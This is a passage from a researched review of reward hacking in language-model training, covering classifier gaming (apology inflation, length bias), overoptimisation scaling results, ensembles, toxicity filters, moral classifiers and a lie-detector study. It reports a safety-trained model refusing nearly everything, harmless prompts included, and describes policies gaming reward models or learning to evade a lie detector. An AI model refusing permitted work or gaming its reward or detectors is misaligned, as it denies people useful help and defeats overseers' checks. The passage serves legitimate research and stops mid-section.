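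In an invented example, each sentence a chatbot writes explains something, apologises or does neither. A panel values these at 2, 1 and 0 points, while the classifier scores them 1, 2 and 0. The chatbot starts with equal amounts of each, and training changes the mix in the direction that raises the classifier score fastest.

| Stage | Explaining | Apologising | Neither | Classifier's average | Panel's average |
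|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No empty sentences left | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, apologies replace empty sentences, which raises both the classifier's score and the panel's score. Once the empty sentences are gone, further apologies can only replace explanations, and the panel's score falls. The fall begins because nothing is left that can be removed without harm; the classifier's scoring rule has not changed.

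The angle between the two directions, after discarding any component that no policy could follow, measures the disagreement between the two rewards. In this example it is 60 degrees. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, the true reward must rise at first. It may fall later, each time the path meets a new side and turns. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely, and if the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

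Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping early. The developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy score / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

On the chatbot's second stretch, the path is 60 degrees away from the classifier's direction. If the panel's direction could be another 60 degrees away, the path and the panel's direction could be 120 degrees apart, and moving further could reduce the panel's score. The rule therefore stops training when the empty sentences run out, which is where the panel's score peaks. If the developer knew that θ was at most 20 degrees, the path and the panel's direction could be at most 80 degrees apart, so training could safely continue.

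Tests of the theory used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and varied how hard each policy optimised its proxy. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle, most of which would have kept rising. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule may offer no protection.

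The angle is hard to determine for a learned classifier. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data, or by asking experts to evaluate some policies directly. They also derive a method for finding the policy with the best worst-case result over all true rewards within the angle. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single one.

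### Low average error and a bad policy

A developer usually knows a classifier's average error on test examples, but not the angle between two reward functions. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) examines why a low average error does not guarantee a good policy. Rare replies have little effect on the average, but training may make them common.

The apology classifier overrated the three-apology replies by 1.5 points and the grovelling ones by 6. These made up 2.9 and 0.1 per cent of the original data respectively, so the average error was only 0.05 points. A policy that always grovels scores 3 with the panel, when it could have scored 5.5. If grovelling replies had been ten times rarer in the data, the classifier's average error would have been lower, but it would still have scored grovelling highest.

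For any error level above zero, we can construct such a case by making the overrated reply rare enough in the data. But if every possible reply makes up at least a share q of the data and the average error is δ, no single error can exceed δ/q. The policy that maximises the classifier's score then falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2δ/q.

Such coverage is impossible for language models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 different 100-token replies, so any dataset omits nearly all of them. Developers have to rely on the classifier to generalise sensibly to replies unlike those it was trained on.

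### Random rewards and perfect optimisers

One objection is that some of these results depend on unrealistic assumptions. Karwowski and colleagues drew their true rewards at random and made each proxy by mixing a true reward with a second random one. Developers instead fit a classifier to people's judgements, which should bring it closer to the true reward but may concentrate its errors in particular features, such as length or apologies. The 19.3 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often real training runs go wrong. The geometric explanation and the stopping rule do not depend on random draws and apply to any pair of rewards within the assumed angle.

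Other results concern a policy that maximises its objective perfectly, which no developer of a large model achieves. *Correlated Proxies*, for example, defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimal policy for the proxy does worse than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The *Correlated Proxies* definition excludes proxies that were never correlated with the goal, but it has limited application to a training run that stops before the policy is optimal.

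Skalse and colleagues avoided this assumption by requiring only that training tends to move towards higher proxy scores. They also showed that their theorem still holds when restricted to policies that score within a fixed margin of the maximum, however narrow, or to nearly deterministic policies. However, their definition is so general that it includes incorrect rankings that training would never encounter.

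Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy tails also doesn't establish which policies training would find. They showed that some policies have a high score, a low KL divergence and no improvement in the trait, but other high-scoring policies exist too. They thought ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might allow the trait to improve as well.

### Selection by training and deliberate gaming

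A teacher who drills test answers and a chatbot that piles up apologies both raise a score without doing much for the trait it is meant to measure, so the earlier correlation between score and trait is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Selecting the highest scorer can also favour inflated scores, even when nobody is gaming. If a government gives an award to the hospital with the best results out of a hundred, the winner will probably do less well the next year because some of its success was luck.

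A teacher can plan to alter pupils' answers before anyone has tried it, but reinforcement learning can only make a reply more common once the policy has produced it, or something similar that also scores well. If the chatbot never wrote a grovelling reply or anything close to one, training couldn't reinforce grovelling. This gives some protection in a short training run but less in a long one, because a reply with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing will probably turn up at least once in a few million attempts.

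People may stop gaming a score because they fear an audit, but an audit changes a trained policy only if the results affect its training. A panel that plays no part in training therefore can't deter bad replies, though the policy also can't learn to please it. This protection weakens if the developer trains many models and keeps the one the panel rates highest. The panel's score is then also used for selection, and the winning model's score will probably be somewhat inflated, like the hospital's.

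The Kenyan schools stopped entering extra pupils for exams when the prizes ended, but a chatbot keeps apologising after the classifier is removed, because training has changed its parameters. The developer has to train the habit out or go back to an earlier version of the model.

Manheim and Garrabrant associate deliberate corruption of a measure with the adversarial Goodhart effect. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out that they define this kind by the presence of an agent, but define the regressional and extremal kinds statistically. An agent can exploit either statistical weakness, so the same reply could result from blind selection or from a plan. Gao and colleagues thought that the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, but that later systems might be able to. A model that did so would be much closer to the dishonest teacher,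 and the scores alone might not reveal the difference.

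## Model experiments that score the result against a known standard

The mathematical results show how a proxy can fail, but not whether training a real language model leads to those failures, or how much training it takes. To find out, researchers have to optimise many models by different amounts and compare each one's proxy score with its gold-standard score. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind, using a large reward model as the gold standard.

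### A reward model that plays the human

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on people's preferences between answers to written instructions. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. In each of 100,000 pairs, the gold model labelled the answer it scored higher as the preferred one.

The researchers then trained the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Each label recorded which answer had won a comparison, but not the gold scores. The researchers optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

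With both methods the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the gold score, Gao and colleagues let d stand for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. They settled on two formulas:

Best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink as d grows. The researchers estimated both separately for each method from the results. The table below shows values of the best-of-n formula for invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

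| Answers drawn per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The peak lies at d = α/2β, which here is 2, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The top of the curve is quite flat. Six draws already give about three-quarters of the maximum gain, and going past the peak, from 148 draws to 1,000, loses only 5 per cent of that maximum. On these numbers, a developer using best-of-n would lose little by stopping somewhat early or late, and in practice could never make enough draws to lose the whole gain.

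Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on new data, which matters because a flexible formula can fit almost any set of results after the fact. They chose the formula using data with at most 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula described it well.

The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently, because log d grows much more slowly than d. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the same invented coefficients, d is about 20 at the peak and the KL divergence is about 400, though the real coefficients differ between the two methods. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

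The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence. In this comparison, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher peak gold score.

### Larger classifiers and more labels

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. For both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

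More labels helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same labels repeatedly made little difference. On a standard measure of prediction error, where guessing scores 0.693, proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while proxies trained for one pass on 8,000 different comparisons scored 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer labels to reach the threshold, although other experiments inside OpenAI had suggested that they would.

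The researchers could not find a clean rule for how α and β change with the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule for the best gain a developer can achieve. With M labelled comparisons and a policy that may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, that gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

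The argument assumes a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The best of 2M draws is, on average, at most √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the mean, so the labels can't lead a developer to anything better than that. A separate argument limits the gain of a policy within a KL divergence of K to √(2K) standard deviations, however good the labels are.

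These limits imply that adding comparisons raises the ceiling slowly. In the model's most favourable case, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. The limits also imply that K, the amount of optimisation, should grow in step with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or ten times as many draws in best-of-n.

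To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 57 per cent for M. The fits were slightly worse when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

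The experiment is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation. The simplified model assumes that labels give no information about answers nobody has compared, but the proxies scored answers to prompts absent from their training data, evidently with some success. The researchers also used the gold score to find the best number of draws for each proxy, which a developer without a gold standard couldn't do. They trained no policies with reinforcement learning and used no human labels.

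### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a more capable policy exploits a proxy's flaws sooner. They compared their usual policy with a larger one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Because they compared only two sizes, this is weak evidence about the much larger models that developers train now.

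In this experiment, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers trained policies with penalties of different strengths and plotted each policy's gold score against its KL divergence. All the policies followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, but it did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence.

The proxy score at a given KL divergence was higher with the penalty than without it. The penalty therefore increased score inflation, and a developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the penalty was improving the answers. The researchers left it out of their other experiments for this reason, though they cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far the policy could move in each update, and they could not explain why this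 limit seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did.

Developers can also retrain the reward model periodically on fresh labels for the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they estimated its effect with their formula. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is the single-round gain plus β × d × log k. With the invented coefficients and d = 8, four rounds would raise the total gain from 3.8 to 6.6.

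The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the rounds move the policy steadily away from its starting point. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the formula would then allow unlimited gains. Fresh labels also don't reduce ordinary random error, which is part of α, because the extra term involves only β.

### People as the judges

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct, but the gold model can score a worse answer higher. One sample question in the study by Gao and colleagues was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48. It gave 0.55 to the answer that the proxy picked from 30,000 samples, which described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages passing vehicles, so the experiment would count the pothole answer as an improvement.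 The researchers acknowledged that their method could not detect overoptimisation caused by a mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

The best check on this is an earlier experiment with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on hired labellers' comparisons of pairs of summaries. To see how far they could optimise against it, they trained a range of policies on an early version's scores, with KL penalties from strong to weak. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who had posted.

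Policies that had moved a little way from the starting model wrote better summaries, according to the labellers. With more optimisation, the labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Real improvement, then score inflation, then overoptimisation therefore also appear when people do the judging. The human data are too sparse to show whether the formulas also hold.

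The same project shows how much a developer can gain before that point. In the final comparison, labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries, 43 per cent of the time. For the best policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was still about 65 per cent after adjusting for its longer summaries.

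The allowance was necessary because the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. The researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6 per cent of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time.

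A learned classifier was still a better target than ROUGE, a long-used formula that grades a summary by counting how many words and phrases it shares with a reference version. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to raise ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and much lower than it did with their reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' judgements about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50 per cent, which is chance level, on summaries from the policies trained on human feedback.

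### Policies that act as their own reward model

Since 2023 many developers have skipped the separate reward model and trained the policy directly on the labelled comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with this approach, so skipping the reward model did not remove the problem.

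The mathematical results showed that, under a KL penalty, the best policy rescales each answer's starting probability according to its score. Direct methods use this relationship in reverse, calculating an answer's score from how much more probable the policy has made it. A policy therefore implies a reward model. The best-known direct method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts these implied scores into the standard fitting rule for reward models and adjusts the policy until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use slightly different fitting rules.

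The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit summaries, trying seven penalty strengths for each method and size. The gold standard was the win rate, which is how often OpenAI's GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

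The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, although they had designed it for a different training method. The best-of-n formula fitted about equally well, so the results give no reason to prefer either. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues explained the decline by pointing out that the labels leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the only possible answers are A, B and C, and the starting model makes A and B equally likely. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then satisfies the fitting rule, whether it gives each of them half or gives each 0.5 per cent and puts the remaining 99 per cent on C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved a substantial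 share of probability to sequences that were not in the data.

The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implied scores predicted people's choices had no clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer could see accuracy improve while the summaries got worse. GPT-4's win rates did show the decline, though its judgements are themselves only a proxy for readers' preferences.

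Length was again one of the easiest features to exploit, especially for the smaller models, whose implied scores tracked summary length more closely. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent the fall, so the models must also have been exploiting other features.

### Scoring with several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. A developer can therefore train several models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. This resembles Kleinberg and Raghavan's finding that a second measure is useful when each way of gaming the measures raises only one of them.

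Suppose five politeness classifiers each give a courteous explanation 5 points, but score the reply with six apologies at 9, 8, 8, 3 and 2. The table shows three ways to combine the scores.

| Rule | Courteous explanation | Six apologies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | 5 | 1.8 |

The average still puts the apologies first, because three classifiers badly overrate them. Taking the lowest score solves the problem as long as at least one classifier scores the reply correctly, though it can score a good answer too low if one classifier underrates it. Subtracting part of the variance penalises any reply on which the classifiers disagree.

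Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in an experiment modelled on OpenAI's. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels in place of human labellers. In some runs they reversed a quarter of these labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same labels but from different random starting settings.

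In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. An ensemble of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the cautious rules reduced the fall in the gold score but did not prevent it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing the fall took a penalty of 0.2, and the policy ended up clearly worse than it could have been. This fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to make a poor reward model safe also ends useful training too soon.

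Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five members disagreed as training went on. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about two and a half times when the policy trained on the average, but only by about 20 per cent when it trained on the rule that penalised disagreement. Training on the average evidently led the policy towards answers that some members overrated.

### Flaws that all the reward models share

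An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make, such as all five classifiers giving the six apologies 9 points. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed that members of real ensembles often share errors. They used human labels instead of a gold model and varied how much the members had in common.

Developers make a reward model by pretraining a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tuning it on the labelled comparisons. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more often,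 and so were more likely to overrate the same answers.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better as a result. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, the summaries they chose beat the starting model's 90 per cent of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and averaged 85.3 per cent for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, scores from the still larger model often fell with single reward models and with ensembles that shared pretraining. With ensembles that had different pretraining, they fell only when the members were very small.

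Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and most later work has tried to reduce the amount ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a single language model with three separate scoring outputs. A policy trained on one ordinary reward model showed the familiar rise and fall, while the three-output version did about as well as a full ensemble of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save compute, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, or giving each member its own small set of added parameters. Members with their own added parameters resisted gaming better than members that differed only in their final scoring output. All of these methods save compute by letting the members share more, which is likely to make their mistakes more alike.

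Even different pretraining did not remove the most visible flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that the policies had picked up in training and that the labelled data did not explain:

- Only about 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the labelled data contained lists, and people preferred them no more often than other answers. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists.
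- People slightly preferred longer summaries. Training on the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, and also doubled the longest stretch of material they shared with the original post.
- A third group of reward models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. Training on these made the summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a summary that says less contains fewer errors.

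The ensemble did not penalise these habits because its members agreed about them. Disagreement between models is a good sign of uncertainty for answers near the border between good and bad, but not for answers unlike anything in the training data, where all the models may extend the same mistaken pattern. The researchers did not ask people to rate the results, so we don't know how much readers would have minded the lists or the extra length.

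These findings also raise a doubt about the more favourable results from Coste and colleagues. Their gold model was itself trained on human preferences, so if it shared the proxies' bias towards long answers, it would have scored longer answers as better. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of error in their own work. They evaluated the reinforcement learning policies with both a large reward model trained on the same preference labels as the ensembles and a general language model not trained on those labels. They found more overoptimisation with the general model.

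## Model experiments with classifiers of toxicity, moral conduct and honesty

Most of the reward models in those experiments scored an answer's overall quality, which mixes accuracy, tone, length and other traits. A classifier of a single trait allows a more direct test, because researchers can measure separately whether that trait improved. They have run such tests on toxicity, moral conduct and honesty. Some tests used the classifier as a training signal, while others used it only to filter or steer a model, which selects less strongly for outputs the classifier misjudges.

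### Toxicity scores and human ratings

Toxicity classifiers detect comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when developers use these classifiers to make a language model less toxic. Their main classifier was Perspective API, a widely used tool trained on labelled online comments.

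They tried three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The first removed web pages with high toxicity scores from the training data, and the strictest version kept only 22 per cent of the pages. The second had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt and kept the first one that another classifier rated as clean, or the cleanest if none passed. The third used a small classifier to steer the model's internal calculations away from toxic text as it wrote. None of them used reinforcement learning.

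The researchers had the model continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often Perspective rated at least one continuation as probably toxic. With all three methods combined, this happened for 8 per cent of toxic prompts, down from 87 per cent, and 1 per cent of harmless prompts, down from 44 per cent.

People then rated 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters for each text. Their toxicity ratings fell too, and versions with lower classifier scores generally had lower human ratings. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, but toxicity does appear to have fallen.

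The classifier was much less reliable on the texts that still scored highly for toxicity after detoxification. Perspective marked some continuations from strongly detoxified models as likely to be toxic, but people judged most of these harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the high-scoring texts from the model with the strictest data filter.

False alarms can make up a growing share of a classifier's flags even while a model is improving. Suppose a classifier flags 80 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones. If detoxification removes 95 per cent of the toxic texts but only half of the harmless ones, 4 toxic texts and 5 harmless ones remain. Toxicity has fallen sharply, but most of the flagged texts are now harmless, so a developer who keeps trying to reduce the flags will mainly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues could not tell whether lower scores would bring any further benefit.

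### Text by and about minority groups

Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless text that mentions minority groups, partly because those groups' names are common in abusive comments. They also tend to give higher scores to African-American English. A developer who filters training data with such a classifier therefore removes a lot of ordinary writing by and about these groups.

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect through prediction error, or how poorly a model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text. Filtering the training data raised the error for every group they examined, but by different amounts. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors about equally well. Afterwards, it predicted those about women less well than those about men. Among the ethnic groups compared, the error rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which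 the model had originally predicted best. The error was already higher for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering also raised it more.

A large bias can also raise prediction error only slightly. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, the error on a text of n tokens rises by at most −(log ε)/n per token. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of texts that mention actresses and lets the rest through. Then ε is 0.01, and the error on a text of 100 tokens can rise by at most 0.046 per token. For comparison, the strictest data filter raised the error by 0.17 even on the least toxic web pages.

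In one respect the classifier made the detoxified model look worse than it was. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective still scored the model's continuations of African-American English as more toxic than its continuations of white-aligned English. People who rated a sample of the continuations found similar, low levels of toxicity in both groups.

### A safety classifier as the only reward

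Developers now use safety classifiers in reinforcement learning as well as in filters. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier from Alibaba that labels replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team used it to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on prompts that asked for harmful content. A reply scored 1 if the classifier labelled both the reply and the model's reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise.

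The team judged the result with WildGuard, a separate safety classifier that also detects refusals, and a much larger Qwen model, to avoid using the classifier they had trained against. The table shows results for the version that answers without writing out its reasoning first. "Combined reward" is a second training run that also rewarded helpfulness.

| | Before training | Safety reward only | Combined reward |
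|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to the large Qwen model | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |

With the safety reward alone, both independent measures rose to almost 100 per cent, mainly because the model had learned to refuse nearly everything. The test contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model must have refused at least about 135 of the harmless prompts.

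These refusals count as gaming if the developer wanted an assistant that was both safe and useful, because the proxy score rose while usefulness fell. The English eye clinic similarly met its target for new patients at the expense of existing ones. If the developer wanted only harmlessness, the refusals were not gaming, since a refusal contains nothing harmful.

The combined reward used a second classifier to score helpfulness, but capped the score at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe reply. Refusals fell below their original level, and safety still improved greatly. However, the large Qwen model classified about one reply in seven as unsafe, compared with one in 300 under the safety reward alone. That model may share some of the training classifier's errors, because the team used an earlier version of it to help label the classifier's training data.

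*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes another way to discourage refusals. The researchers used a moderation classifier's harmfulness score as the reward on harmful prompts and a general reward model on harmless and ambiguous ones. They found this balanced safety and refusals better than using one reward model for all prompts.

### Moral conduct in text games

A classifier of moral conduct has to evaluate actions, and the same action can be kind or cruel depending on the circumstances. This is often studied in text games, where a player types commands and reads what happens. Researchers can record every action and have people label it.

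The early work used a children's comic strip, *Goofus & Gallant*, in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) describes a classifier trained on text about the two boys. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues then used this classifier to influence agents in three small games they had written (*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, 2021). The agents played a child getting ready for a team match, a superhero stopping a bank robbery, and a post-office clerk who had to stamp forms.

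One experiment compared an ordinary agent, trained only on a game's rewards, with three others. Two were trained on rewards multiplied by a number based on a classifier's score. The third was trained on the unchanged rewards, but the classifier adjusted the probability of each action before the agent chose.

In the superhero game, the ordinary agent usually took the shorter, more violent route, while the two agents with altered rewards almost always took the peaceful one. In the post office game, where the clerk lost points for helping a customer, the same two agents helped almost nobody. This may be because their reward was the game's points multiplied by a moral score. Helping earned no points, so even a good moral score left the reward at zero. The agent whose actions the classifier adjusted directly helped far more often, but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest game score.

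Al Nahian and colleagues counted good actions using their own labels, which they hid from the agents. This check was independent but loose, because in two of the games they counted an action as good if it was unnecessary for the task and did not make the player fail. Taken literally, that rule would include annoying a team-mate.

The classifier was also crude outside the comic. On its scale of approval, helping team-mates scored 0.36 on average, annoying them 0.35, and walking south 0.28. Its scores depended heavily on wording. People hired online wrote three descriptions of each action, and with one set the superhero agent mixed peaceful and violent methods.

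In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) had a much better independent measure. They obtained the source code of 25 commercial adventure games from the 1980s, and a team spent six months marking every point at which a player could do something good or bad. Each harmful act scored from 1 to 3, so that murder counted for more than theft. An agent's harm score was its total for one attempt at a game.

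The researchers trained the moral classifier on short descriptions of everyday situations, separate from the games. The classifier received a short sentence describing each action the agent was considering. If the classifier's score passed a threshold, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the action's estimated value, which in practice ruled it out. They also ran versions in which the agent could still take the action but lost half a point, and versions that replaced the classifier with the human labels.

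| | Average harm score | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Classifier rules actions out | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Classifier reduces the reward | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Human labels rule actions out | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Human labels reduce the reward | 1.26 | 3.6% |

Harm therefore fell by an independent measure, by 39 per cent when the classifier ruled actions out. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64 per cent reduction, apparently because they divided the drop by the lower score instead of the original one. They also report less harm in 23 of the 25 games, but their results for individual games show it in 22. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction.

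The human labels reduced harm by 96 per cent with little loss of progress, so the classifier was missing most of the harm that the agent could have avoided. The classifier was only 63 per cent accurate on a difficult test of moral judgement. Its only input was the wording of the action, and an apparently innocent command can have cruel results in a particular scene.

Using the classifier as a reward worked slightly less well than using it to rule actions out, because a half-point penalty is a weaker deterrent than a ban. The same change made a larger difference with the human labels, so the gap does not suggest that the agents had learned to exploit the classifier. The experiment also shows little about the later scenes, because the agents completed less than 4 per cent of each game on average.

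*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) continues this approach with better classifiers, which detect ethical violations, harm to others' wellbeing and power-seeking with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. The researchers trained the agents on game rewards alone and used the classifiers only after training, to adjust the probability of each action. Classifier errors therefore cannot affect the rewards that agents receive in training.

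### A lie detector in the labelling process

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested honesty under much stronger pressure. In their scenario, a developer relies on cheap labellers to choose between replies. These labellers prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth unless they notice the lie. Expert reviewers would notice it, but having them check every reply would cost too much, so the developer uses an automatic lie detector to choose which replies the experts see.

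The experiment used DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples that the researchers generated with several leading language models. Each example has background, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one example, the background includes a log showing that an entertainment app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave counted a reply as deceptive only if the background directly contradicted it, which left little room for argument about what was a lie.

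The detector was a simple statistical classifier that read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers trained it on 5 per cent of the examples, using the correct labels. They then ran it on the remaining examples and simulated the labellers' choices with a fixed set of rewards:

- 2 points for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 point for a truthful reply
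- −1 point for a lie that the detector caught

The researchers used the standard rule for fitting reward models to turn these rewards into simulated labellers' choices. An undetected lie scores one point more than the truth, so the labellers choose it about 73 per cent of the time. A caught lie scores two points less than the truth, so they choose it 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 per cent, of the time. Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5 per cent, which would require a gap of about three points, but at either rate the labellers usually choose the truth over a caught lie.

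The rewards are designed to leave an incentive to lie. If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie from the dataset earns 2 − 3t points, which equals the 1 point for honesty when t is one-third. With a detector that catches 70 per cent, the average lie earns −0.1 points, so a policy whose lies resembled those in the dataset would earn much more by being honest. Lying could earn more than honesty at that detection rate only if the policy's lies escaped the detector more often than the dataset's did.

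### Detector accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty

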